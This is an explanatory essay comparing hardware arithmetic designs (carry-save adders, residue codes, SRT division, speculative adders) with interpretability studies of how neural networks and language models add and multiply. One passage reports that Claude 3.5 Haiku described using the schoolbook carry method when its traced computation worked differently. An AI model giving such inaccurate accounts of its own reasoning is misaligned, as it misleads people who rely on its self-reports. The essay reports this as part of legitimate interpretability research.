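Carries can be much larger in multiplication than in the addition of two numbers, where a carry is never more than 1. When we multiply two four-digit numbers by hand, the fullest column holds four products of up to 81 each, and the carry out of it can reach 35. Hardware multipliers have the same problem, so engineers put off the carrying until the end. To do this they need a redundant representation, which allows several ways of writing the same number. Engineers also use redundancy for an unrelated purpose, to protect numbers against errors.

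### Saving carries for later

A carry-save adder turns three binary numbers into two with the same total. For 5 + 6 + 7, the inputs are 101, 110 and 111. The units column contains two 1s, so the adder writes 0 and saves a carry for the twos column. The twos column also contains two 1s, so the adder again writes 0 and saves a carry. The fours column contains three 1s, so the adder writes 1 and saves a carry. No column's result depends on a carry from another, so the adder can process all three at once. The written digits are 100, or 4, and the saved carries, moved one place to the left, are 1110, or 14, which gives a total of 18.

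If we add the two outputs column by column without carrying, we get 1210, which means one eight, two fours, one two and no units. This is also 18, which is 10010 in ordinary binary because ordinary binary has no digit 2. Rahimi and Azarpeyvand (2026), in *MRUD*, call a number system redundant when it has more possible digit values than its base.

Multipliers rely on carry-save addition because they have many numbers to add. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers the long way produces 64 rows. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) explains that reducing c rows to two takes c − 2 carry-save additions, here 62, and many of them can run at the same time. An arrangement that Chris Wallace introduced in the 1960s groups the rows in threes, which reduces 64 rows to 43, then 29, and leaves two after ten rounds. The circuit needs an ordinary adder with carries only for those last two rows.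 However, comparing two numbers still requires a subtraction with carries, so *Modular Multiplication without Carry Propagation (Algorithm Description)* (2022) treats multiplication with a modulus as a harder case.

Algirdas Avizienis described another redundant system in 1961, in which digits can be negative. Suppose the digits in base ten run from −6 to 6. Each column adds its two digits. If the total is 6 or more, the column subtracts 10 and carries 1 to the left. If it is −6 or less, the column adds 10 and carries −1. The result is always between −5 and 5, so the column can absorb a carry from the right without producing another.

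In 44444 + 55556, the columns add up to 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10. Each column carries 1 to the left, leaving −1, −1, −1, −1 and 0. The carried 1s cancel the −1s, which gives 100000. If we change the final 6 to a 5, the units column leaves −1 instead of 0, and the answer becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, or 100000 − 1. Only the last digit of the answer changes, whereas in ordinary decimal notation every digit would change as 100000 became 99999.

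Turning that answer into 99999 still requires a borrow through every column. Redundant digits therefore save the most time when a circuit does many additions before converting the result. Rahimi and Azarpeyvand tested this with a unit that repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By converting only once, at the end, it processed up to 64 per cent more data per second than a design from a standard commercial library.

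### What a network might store

*Signed Digit Addition and Related Operations with Threshold Logic* (Cotofana and Vassiliadis, 2000) gives a reason to look for redundant digits in neural networks. It describes circuits built from threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, as in an early model of the neuron. Two layers of these gates can add signed-digit numbers of any length, using weights that don't grow with the length. Three layers can multiply, but the base and the number of inputs per gate must grow with the length of the numbers. These designs show that a shallow network could use redundant digits, but not that training would lead it to do so.

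Multiplying 47 by 86 without carrying gives 4 × 8 = 32 in the hundreds column, 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 in the tens column and 7 × 6 = 42 in the units column. These column sums represent the product, because 32 × 100 + 80 × 10 + 42 = 4042. The representation is redundant because different column sums can represent the same number. The product of 94 and 43 is also 4042, but its column sums are 36, 43 and 12. A network that postponed its carries would hold values like these and convert them to ordinary digits later.

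A network's stored columns are a redundant code for a number only if they add up to that number when multiplied by their place values. Finding a column value of more than one digit is not enough. Suppose the hundreds, tens and units columns hold 32, 80 and 42, which add up to 4042, and we carry from right to left. The units pass 4 to the tens, which become 84, and the tens pass 8 to the hundreds, which become 40. We can write the answer from 40, 84 and 42, but these values add up to 4882 because each carry counts in two columns. In the addition models of Quirke and colleagues, the hypothesis that each column stores its whole sum had already failed, but there is more reason to postpone carries in multiplication.

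### Running sums

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, writing the units first. A model trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1 per cent of products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. Another two-layer model reached 100 per cent. Its training text at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then removed a few tokens at a time until none were left.

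In the successful model, each first-layer head attends to one pair of digits at a time, one from each number. At later positions, the second layer collects the pairs it needs. To write the hundreds digit, for example, it reads from a position where a first-layer head had attended to the two tens digits. The researchers describe this as caching partial products. The output of such a head is roughly a weighted average of two digit vectors, so it identifies a pair such as 7 and 6, but another component still has to compute their product, 42. Hardware multipliers split the task in a similar way, since they also form all the digit products before combining them, but so do people who multiply on paper.

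The researchers then trained probes to read each column's running sum, which is the sum of its products plus the incoming carry. In the tens column of 47 × 86, this is 80 + 4 = 84. The probes were much more accurate on the successful model than on the one that had failed. By the test above, a running sum is a stored intermediate value rather than a redundant digit, since it already includes the carry. The probes leave some doubt about whether the model stores 84 or only 80. Most of the variation in a running sum comes from the products, so a probe could predict it fairly well from an activation that held only the column sum. A probe trained on column sums alone would be a useful comparison.

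Bai and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with an extra penalty for failing to represent the running sums. It reached 99 per cent accuracy without being trained on intermediate steps. This shows that running sums help a transformer learn to multiply, but the researchers chose what the model should store. The earlier model also had some guidance, since its training text for 12 × 34 would have contained 48, 360 and their total, 408, with the carries already done.

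The model's final layer places the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. The pentagon gives the remainder modulo 2 and the corner gives the remainder modulo 5, so the prism is a residue number system for a single digit, in which 7 is (1, 2). Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 typically explained 99 per cent of the variation in the final layer and 84 per cent in the embeddings. For random values, five such waves would explain about 56 per cent. The period-10 wave repeats what the other two determine, so the digit code is redundant, but the redundancy is unrelated to carries.

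### A carry on a ring

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on the same task without intermediate steps and with the leading digit first. A model trained without spaces between the digits got 1 per cent of products right, while three models trained with spaces got 89, 80 and 78 per cent. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so with spaces it predicts each answer digit from a position where it has no other digit to represent. The researchers suggest this as a plausible reason for the improvement, though they ran the format without spaces only once.

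The activations at these spaces form rings. After the fourth layer, the angle around the ring at the space before the thousands digit varies with the carry into the thousands column, which can be as large as 26. By the last layer, the activations group by the digit the model is about to write.

The researchers tested the ring by patching. They paired questions whose thousands columns had the same or nearly the same sum but different incoming carries, and copied the activation at the space from one run to the other. When they replaced a carry of 10 with a carry of 5, the model wrote the digit implied by the new carry in 46 per cent of cases after the third layer, 67 per cent after the fourth and 84 per cent after the fifth. In another test, with carry differences of several sizes, the digit shifted by the expected amount at least 95 per cent of the time. The ten-thousands column's carry, however,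 first had an effect at the space before the digit to the column's left, which the model writes earlier and which depends on the same carry.

These results do not prove that the space holds the carry alone, as Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the column sum is 42 in both questions, with a carry of 5 in the first and 10 in the second. The totals are then 47 and 52, so a successful patch from the first question to the second changes the digit from 2 to 7, whether the space holds the carry or the total. Different column sums would separate the two explanations. If the second question had a column sum of 43, copying the carry of 5 would give 48 and the digit 8, while copying the total of 47 would still give the digit 7.

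A carry-save adder also keeps carries apart from digits, but its carries are unfinished. If each column of 47 × 86 sends its carry one place to the left, the hundreds column sends 3 to the thousands and receives 8 from the tens. It then holds 10, so it has to send another 1, which makes the finished carry into the thousands 4. Satariyan and colleagues measured the finished carry, which includes the effect of every column to the right. Whether the space holds this carry or the total, it's an intermediate result of ordinary carrying, and the model hasn't postponed any carries by that point.

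### Redundant digits by design

Two recent systems do use redundant digits in the engineer's sense, but only because researchers built or taught the code. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a neural cellular automaton, a grid in which one small network updates every cell from its neighbours. The products of the binary digits move diagonally into a single column, whose cells can hold 2, 3 or more. At each step, every cell in the column keeps its remainder modulo 2 and passes the rest on as a carry, so all carries move one place at once, as in carry-save addition. Wei trained the 321-parameter network on single steps of exactly this rule, using numbers of at most six bits, and it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without a mistake in the tests. Transformers learned the single steps just as well but failed when they had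 to repeat them.

*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) describes a network that turns a number into a vector with a slot for each decimal place. Its general-purpose layers did not learn the carries in multiplication, so the researchers designed a multiplication module that first produces digits from 0 to 13. Weighted by place value, these digits add up to the product, and each remaining carry is only 0 or 1. The module also received training signals for the intermediate values. It was 99.95 per cent accurate when given a fixed, clean code for each digit, but only 29 to 44 per cent accurate when given number vectors from another network trained only to reproduce its input.

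Engineers use carry-save arithmetic to add many numbers, a task pretrained language models do badly. Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers and found that accuracy dropped sharply as the count rose. They attribute the drop to the models looking only one column ahead. With two numbers, that column leaves the carry uncertain only when its digits sum to 9. With four numbers, carries can be as large as 3, and the carry is uncertain when the digits sum to 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. With random digits, the chance of an uncertain carry rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The drop in accuracy is only weak evidence against a redundant code, because a model could have every column sum right and still fail to finish the carries before it writes the leading digit.

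No published experiment appears to test directly whether a trained network has found a redundant digit code by itself. Patching could test this with two questions that have the same product, such as 47 × 86 and 94 × 43. Their hundreds columns add up to 32 and 36 before carries. If a network postpones its carries, copying the hundreds value from the second question into the first should change the answer from 4042 to 4442. If the network has already added the incoming carries, the hundreds value is 40 in both questions and the answer should stay the same.

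### Extra remainders

Redundancy against errors requires extra information that is unnecessary when nothing goes wrong. Residue number systems need this redundancy because even a small error in one remainder can greatly change the number represented. With the moduli 7 and 13, the code for 83 is (6, 5). If the 5 becomes a 6, the code is (6, 6), which represents 6.

A redundant residue number system adds further moduli without using the larger range they allow. Suppose we add the modulus 15 to 7 and 13 but still use only the numbers from 0 to 90. The code for 83 is now (6, 5, 8). If the 5 becomes a 6, the only matching number below 7 × 13 × 15 = 1,365 is 188, which is outside the permitted range, so we can detect the error. An error in any single remainder takes the decoded number outside this range, because it changes the number by a multiple of the product of the other two moduli, which is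 at least 91.

We need a fourth modulus, such as 16, to repair the error. The damaged code is then (6, 6, 8, 3). We can leave out one remainder at a time and decode the other three. The result falls between 0 and 90 only when we leave out the damaged remainder, which gives 83. The extra channels add and multiply like the others, so the check also covers mistakes the circuit makes during a calculation.

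This method assumes that most remainders are exactly right and a few may be completely wrong. The robust Chinese remainder theorem instead allows every remainder to be slightly off. *Exact Dynamic Range–Robustness Tradeoff for Chinese Remainder Theorem* (Guo and Xia, 2026) explains that the aim is to find how many whole periods the number contains. Once those counts are right, small errors in the remainders cause only a small error in the result.

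One way to tolerate small measurement errors is to use moduli with a common factor. With moduli 60 and 100, the number 207 has remainders 27 and 7. Suppose we measure them as 29 and 5. The true remainders must differ by a multiple of 20, since 20 divides both moduli, so we round the measured difference of 24 to 20. Between 0 and 299, the remainders differ by 20 only if the number is 180 plus the first remainder and 200 plus the second. The measurements therefore give 180 + 29 = 209 and 200 + 5 = 205, which average 207. This works as long as each error is less than 5. However, the common factor reduces the range. These moduli distinguish only 300 numbers, while moduli of similar size with no common factor would distinguish about 6,000.

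### Overlapping periods in language models

The nested periods that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) also contain redundant information. If we treat them as a redundant residue code, we can calculate how much error the code could correct.

The numbers 14 and 15 have different positions on all six circles, so we can still tell them apart even when several circles are wrong. But 14 and 64 differ only on the circles with periods 20 and 100. Suppose the number is 14 and the period-20 circle wrongly shows 4. The positions are now inconsistent, but we can't tell whether the number is 14 with an error on the period-20 circle or 64 with an error on the period-100 circle. The code can detect any single error but can't always correct it, and it protects the last digit much better than the tens. GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly 10 fit this pattern, because numbers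 10 apart differ on only one circle of its helix.

The robust theorem is a closer comparison in one respect, because activations vary continuously and every circle can be slightly off. Both codes also use periods with common factors. But in the example with 60 and 100, the two remainders together cover a range three times as long as the longer period, while in Llama the longest period already covers the whole range.

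Spare information protects a network only if later layers use it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. When Feucht and colleagues removed Llama's two parity neurons, some probability moved to neighbouring answers, even though the period-10 circle also separates odd from even. The remaining circles didn't fully make up for the loss. When Levy and Geva rotated one digit's circle, the answer usually wasn't the intended one. Other circles may have counteracted the change, but information stored elsewhere may have too. A more direct test would be to disturb one circle and measure whether later layers move it back.

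### Grid cells

Neuroscientists have proposed a similar code for the brain. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire when an animal is at any point on a triangular lattice. A single cell therefore can't show where the animal is, for the same reason that one remainder can't identify a number. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (2015) describes how the cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. Together, the cells in a module give the animal's position within one period of the lattice, which is a remainder in two dimensions.

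In 2008, Fiete and colleagues proposed that the modules work together like the moduli of a residue number system. On a straight track, modules with periods of 40 and 56 centimetres would return to the same pair of positions only every 280 centimetres. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* explains that the range grows exponentially with the number of modules. Sreenivasan and Fiete argued in 2011 that such a code could also correct noise. If an animal uses only a small part of the possible range, most combinations of positions never occur, so a network can recognize a noisy combination and move it to the nearest valid one. Guo and Xia describe the same tradeoff between range and error tolerance in residue number systems, which can tolerate small errors in every remainder if the range is short enough, even when the moduli have no common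 factor.

The modules that the proposal requires are well established, but they would suit a nested code equally well. In that code, the longest period would cover the whole environment and the shorter ones would refine the position, much as in Llama. *From A to Z*, a 2012 review, reports that researchers can work out a rat's location from a small number of grid cells with different spacings. Like a successful probe, this result shows that the cells contain the information, but not that the rest of the brain reads it by combining remainders.

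The choice of periods is also inconclusive. Under certain assumptions, the range is greatest when the periods have no common factor, which is the rule chip designers follow. But *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map* (2019) notes that periods with a common factor also work, over a shorter range. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* (2018) reports that researchers disagreed about whether the code's efficiency depends on precisely tuned periods. A review from August 2026, *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, still cites modelling studies for the claim that grid cells in combination can identify a unique location.

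## Estimates followed by corrections

In a nested code, the long periods show roughly where a number lies and the short ones give its last digit. Engineers also build exact answers from rough ones, but usually in sequence. A circuit quickly finds an approximate answer, and a later step corrects it using further information.

### Newton's method for reciprocals

A chip with a fast multiplier can divide b by a by finding 1/a and multiplying it by b. To find 1/a, Newton's method starts from an estimate x and replaces it with x(2 − ax). For 1/7, starting from 0.1, this gives

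0.1 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.13

0.13 × (2 − 0.91) = 0.1417

0.1417 × (2 − 0.9919) = 0.14285

The true value is 0.142857... The relative error of an estimate is 1 − ax, and each step squares it, because 1 − ax(2 − ax) = (1 − ax)². Here the error falls from 0.3 to 0.09, then 0.0081, then about 0.00007. Once the error is small, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

The starting estimate has to lie between 0 and 2/7. Starting from 0.3, the next value is −0.03, and later values move further away. Chips therefore usually take the first estimate from a small table. After that, only the last step has to be accurate, because later steps correct earlier errors. If a fault changed 0.13 to 0.15, the next step would give 0.1425, which is close to 1/7 again.

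### SRT division and the Pentium

Long division produces the quotient one digit at a time, and each digit must be correct before we compute the next. SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, relaxes this requirement. *Undocumented Corner*, a programming column about the Pentium, dates the algorithm to 1958.

Intel's Pentium processor used a base-4 version, whose quotient digits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step the circuit picks a digit, subtracts that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies the result by 4. To divide 3 by 2, it can start with the digit 1. This leaves 1, which becomes 4 after the multiplication, and the next digit is 2. The quotient is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. It can also start with 2, which leaves −1. This becomes −4, the next digit is −2, and the quotient is 2 − 2/4 = 1.5.

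Because either digit works in such borderline cases, the circuit can select each digit from only the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. This saved time in the Pentium, which kept its remainder in carry-save form and would otherwise have had to finish all the carries at every step. It looked up each digit in a 2,048-entry table, according to *Ken Shirriff Tracks Down Intel's Infamous Pentium FDIV Bug*.

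Later digits can correct only a limited error, because the most they can add is 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, or 2/3. Suppose the remainder is 2.6 times the divisor. If the circuit picks 2, the later digits can add the remaining 0.6. If it picks 0, the quotient comes out too small, because the later digits can't add 2.6.

This happened in the Pentium, whose table had 0 in several places where it needed 2. In 1994 users found that the chip made rare mistakes in division. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel eventually agreed to replace the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million. Edelman (1996) describes Bryant's method for checking whether a table always keeps the remainder within the range that later digits can handle.

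The engineer Tim Coe used the pattern of reciprocals that the Pentium got wrong to infer its division algorithm, then built a model that predicted other failures. *Undocumented Corner* reports that he confirmed these predictions on a real chip. This is a good example of an advance prediction drawn from a known design, but Coe had an advantage that interpretability researchers lack, because the Pentium's designers had taken their algorithm from literature that he could also consult.

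Even so, testing the chip's division could not have exposed every missing entry in the table. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined the silicon and found 16 missing entries, of which only five cause wrong answers. Intel had blamed a faulty script for five omissions, but Shirriff traces all 16 to a mathematical mistake in how the designers defined the table.

### Adders that guess the carry

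Burks and colleagues pointed out in 1946 that long carry chains are rare and that designers could take advantage of this. A speculative adder does so by computing the carry into each column from only a fixed number of columns to its right, called the window.

With a window of 16 columns, the guess is wrong only if one column generates a carry and the next 16 all pass it on. For random binary digits, the probability of this is 1/4 × (1/2)¹⁶ for each starting place. A 64-bit adder has 48 such places, so about one sum in 5,500 comes out wrong.

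*Variable latency speculative addition*, a 2008 paper, describes an adder of this kind and a reliable version that detects and corrects its mistakes. A simple detector checks for 16 neighbouring columns that all propagate. With the figures above, about half of its alarms would be false, because often no carry arrives at the start of the run. A false alarm delays the answer but doesn't make it wrong. *Variable Latency Speculative Parallel Prefix Adders for Unsigned and Signed Operands* (Esposito, De Caro and Strollo, 2016) describes adders in which the correct result follows one clock cycle later. Most sums need no correction, so the average time falls.

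These designs suggest different hypotheses about how a network adds. If it refined a sum as Newton's method refines a reciprocal, early layers would hold a rough value of the whole answer, and later layers would compute a better one from it. A small disturbance to the early value would then have little effect on the final answer. A network that worked like a speculative adder without its repair circuit would add correctly except when columns that sum to 9 filled its window.

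### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, adds two-digit numbers. They had trained a second network, with up to 30 million units called features, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Only a few hundred features are active on any given token, and they are usually easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. The researchers could then trace how features influenced one another on a given prompt.

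To find out what a feature does when the model adds, the researchers recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond to a range of values, such as sums near 92. Others respond only to last digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found one path that estimates the total and another that computes its last digit. In the first, a feature for adding something near 57 contributes to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates the feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for the last digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95. There is also a path of intermediate precision, so the division into two is a simplification.

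The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. The researchers explain why the network needs such a step. Before its nonlinear function, a feature's input is one term that depends on a plus another that depends on b. If we call the total f(a, b), then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that detects sums of 5 should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left have to be positive. But then at least one term on the right is positive too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general detector for sums of 5 therefore needs intermediate features that detect particular combinations, rather than taking the two numbers directly as input.

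The second network only approximates the first, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, so the traced paths are hypotheses about the real model. The researchers tested them by setting groups of features in the model itself to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to the last-digit features of either number suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. Doing it to the approximate features suppressed the estimate but left the last-digit path mostly intact. The researchers kept the model's attention patterns fixed, so the tests don't include any effect the changes would have had on attention.

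Like the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, the feature for 6 and 9 is active outside explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no such procedure in the traced paths. The model had learned from text how to explain addition, and that explanation need not match how it adds.

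### Why an estimate and a last digit are enough

Numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart. If an estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit must therefore be the sum itself. With an estimate e and a last digit d, the answer is

10 × round((e − d)/10) + d

For e = 92 and d = 5, (92 − 5)/10 = 8.7, which rounds to 9, and the answer is 95. An estimate of 90 would be equally close to 85 and 95, so the rule would not determine the answer.

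This method avoids a separate carry, but the estimate needs more precision than the tens digits provide. Rounding 34 and 54 to the nearest ten gives 30 + 50 = 80. The last digit of the sum is 8, and the nearest number to 80 that ends in 8 is 78, but the correct answer is 88. To guarantee a correct answer, the estimate of each number must be off by less than 2.5. Haiku's approximate features seem to be finer than whole tens, since they include values such as 36 and 57.

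The rule also predicts what kind of error should follow when one path fails. A bad estimate should make the answer wrong by a multiple of 10, as GPT-J's answers often are, while a bad last digit should still leave the answer close to the estimate. The interventions in Haiku only partly agree. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. But if the estimate was 92, the rule would give 88, the nearest number ending in 8. Some other signal must have favoured answers in the nineties, possibly the intermediate path or the features the researchers found for numbers that begin with 9. When they suppressed the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, though it should have answered 92 if this had left 6 + 6. The researchers warn against reading too much into these numbers.

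In Haiku, one path finds that the sum is near 92 while another finds that it ends in 5. Neither path corrects the other, since a correction to the estimate of 92 would be 3, the difference between 92 and 95. Newton's method and SRT division both compute their next step from such a difference. The researchers could damage either path with little effect on the other, which would be impossible if one started from the other's result. Haiku therefore combines a coarse code with a fine one. In GPT-J, the line and long circles of the helix could provide the same kind of estimate, and the short circles could provide the last digit.

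A closer hardware analogue is the folding converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a digital number. One part finds which of several ranges contains the voltage. At the same time, another part, whose response repeats from range to range, finds the position within the range. A researcher who looked for this design in Haiku would have correctly predicted the parallel paths, while one who relied on Newton's method would have been wrong about them, even though both designs start from the idea of making a rough answer exact.

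### The same digits in Llama's neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They posed the same 10,000 sums as questions and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to each answer.

They then measured how well a neuron's contribution distinguished sums with a given last digit from all others. The score is the probability that the contribution is greater for a random sum with that last digit than for a random sum without it. A neuron unrelated to the digit scores 0.5, while a perfect one scores 1, or 0 if it responds in the opposite direction. For each of the ten digits, the best neuron scored between 0.94 and 0.999.

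As a check, the researchers repeated the search for remainders modulo 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, all neurons scored between 0.4 and 0.6. For the other moduli, the only clear exceptions were one neuron that distinguishes odd sums from even ones and another, in the last layer, that distinguishes multiples of 5. So the search does not find a neuron for just any remainder.

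Neurons for the tens digit were plentiful but less precise, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may approximate the whole sum instead. One neuron in layer 20 gives some support for this. It scores 0.93 for tens digits of 3 and also for 4, as we would expect if it responds to a range of sums. But a neuron in layer 19 scores 0.86 for a tens digit of 2 and 0.83 for 7. Those digits represent values 50 apart, which fits the period-50 circle in the same family of models better than a simple estimate.

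The replication confirms that a different model has precise neurons for the sum's last digit and coarser ones for its size. It doesn't test whether the two kinds of neuron belong to separate paths or whether the model uses a table of digit pairs, because the search covered only properties of the sum. Its gradient estimates are also weaker evidence than removing the neurons and measuring the effect.

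The researchers found these neurons because they knew from the earlier work on Haiku what to look for. Automatically generated descriptions were little help. For example, the description of a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 7 mentions years in discussions of American presidents. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its automatic system labelled groups of features on about 200 addition prompts, but most labels named individual digits or described a general numerical context, and almost none described a step in the arithmetic. A prior hypothesis did help the researchers study Llama, but it came from another network rather than from hardware.

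### One column of lookahead

Speculative adders are more directly comparable to the models that Baeumel and colleagues studied, which are interesting for how they failed. The models were Mistral 7B, two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, all released in 2023 or 2024. Later models add much more reliably. GPT-4o, for example, scored 100 per cent on sums of three three-digit numbers in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026).

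Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time, so they have to produce the hundreds digit before the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models estimate the carry into the hundreds from the tens digits alone. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so a carry is certain. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and the carry depends on the units. In that case, the proposed rule picks carry or no carry with equal probability. This amounts to a speculative adder with a one-column window that does not correct its errors.

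Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and only a sum of 9 leaves the carry uncertain. From this, the researchers calculate the highest accuracy the rule allows for the hundreds digit:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/19 = 97.4 per cent

This calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so random guessing gives 90 + 5 = 95 per cent. A model could do slightly better by always guessing that there is no carry, because only 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits produce one. That gives 95.5 per cent, the most that any rule with one column of lookahead can achieve.

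Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B got the hundreds digit right 98.8 per cent of the time, above the researchers' limit of 97.4 per cent. Mistral scored 94.0 per cent without an example and 96.2 per cent with one, while the smaller Gemma scored 92.2 and 94.6 per cent. Both of the smaller Gemma's scores and Mistral's score without an example are compatible with the limit, but Gemma 2 9B must use some information from the units.

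The researchers also tested five sets of 100 sums, which show this more clearly. The table gives the accuracy of the hundreds digit.

| Sum of tens digits | Carry from units | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 or less | Yes | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 or more | No | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 | Yes | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| 9 | No | 71% | 75% | 80% |

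All three models make most of their mistakes where the tens digits add up to 9, as the hypothesis predicts. But a model that ignored the units could not tell the last two sets apart, and its average accuracy on them would be 50 per cent however often it guessed a carry. If it guessed a carry 70 per cent of the time, for example, it would be right in 70 per cent of the cases with a carry and 30 per cent of those without. The actual averages are 74 per cent for Mistral, 71.5 for the smaller Gemma and 87 for the larger.

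Baeumel and colleagues attribute the larger Gemma's 94 per cent on sums with a carry to a tendency to write the carry when unsure. If that tendency were all it had to go on, it would score only 6 per cent on the sums without a carry, but it scored 80. The results fit a model that relies mainly on the next column and has a weaker signal from the one after it. A speculative adder, by contrast, makes full use of the columns inside its window and ignores the rest.

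The probes measure the wrong quantity for testing the stricter claim, although their results seem to support it. When Gemma and Mistral were about to write the hundreds digit, a linear probe identified the units digit of the answer less than 24 per cent of the time in any layer, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. But the units affect the hundreds digit only by producing a carry. An activation could encode whether there is a carry without identifying the units digit, so a probe for the carry would be a better test.

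### Where the carry comes from

The evidence is stronger for the one column that the models do use. *Modular Arithmetic*, an earlier paper by Baeumel and others, identified groups of neurons whose activity affects one digit of the answer and leaves the others almost unchanged. When Gemma 2 9B writes the hundreds digit, it has a large group for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens, and none for the units.

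The researchers took sums without a carry, such as 347 + 231 = 578, and replaced the activity of the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31 with their activity on sums such as 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. If those neurons supply the carry, the first digit of the model's answer should change from 5 to 6. Across 200 such tests, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8, so the carry signal passes at least partly through these neurons. The example covers a tens column that produces a carry by itself, so it doesn't show what happens when the column adds up to 9.

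Llama 3 8B got 499 of the 500 sums in the table's five sets right, and its one mistake was on a sum without carries. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it never has to produce the hundreds digit before the rest. The researchers therefore gave it six-digit sums, for which it writes two tokens, and found that accuracy dropped when a carry from the tens had to pass through the hundreds to reach the thousands. The 70-billion-parameter version got the thousands digit right in 79 per cent of sums without carries, 67 per cent of sums where the hundreds produced the carry, and 48 per cent of sums where the carry came from the tens.

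Baeumel and colleagues conclude that both Llama models also look one digit ahead. But the larger model does worse even when the carry comes from the neighbouring column, which a one-column rule should handle. The test also included no sums in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 and no carry arrives, so the 48 per cent could partly reflect a bias against carrying. Tokenization seems to affect where the difficulty occurs, since the same kind of chain caused no errors in Llama 3 8B when it fell within one token.

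### Repair after the first digit

A speculative adder delays its answer when its detector signals a possible error. A language model that answers directly uses the same number of layers for every token, so it can't do extra computation before it writes the hundreds digit. Writing out intermediate steps would give it more computation, but in these tests the models were asked for only the answer.

Another possible kind of repair comes from SRT division, where later digits make up for an error in an earlier one. Models' mistakes show a hint of this. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that wrongly starts with 4 may continue with 00, and 400 is the closest it can then get to 398. With negative digits it could reach 398 exactly by writing 4, 0 and −2, but ordinary decimal notation doesn't allow them.

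The researchers' other example is less clear. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that starts with 3 may write 391. They interpret this too as compensating for the wrong first digit, since 391 is closer to the correct answer than 301. But 399 would be closer still, and leaving out the carry from the units also gives 391. To distinguish these explanations, one could force the model to start with a wrong hundreds digit on sums without carries. For 231 + 124 = 355, a model that compensates should follow a forced 4 with 00, while one that works out each column separately should follow it with 55.

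## Analog sums and collections of heuristics

A textbook on digital adders would have suggested carry states, running sums or guessed carries, but not two other findings. One small network turned its binary inputs into a single continuous quantity, as an analog circuit does. In several language models, researchers found many neurons that each detect a simple pattern, and concluded that no algorithm connects them.

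### A network for adding 8-bit numbers

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Casey Primozic describes training small networks to add two 8-bit binary numbers and drop any carry out of the leftmost column. Each network received all 16 bits at once, as 1 or −1, and output the eight bits of the sum. Primozic expected the neurons to act as logic gates and form something like an ordinary binary adder. A carry can run through all eight columns, as in 11111111 + 00000001 = 00000000, so a network seemed likely to need at least eight layers.

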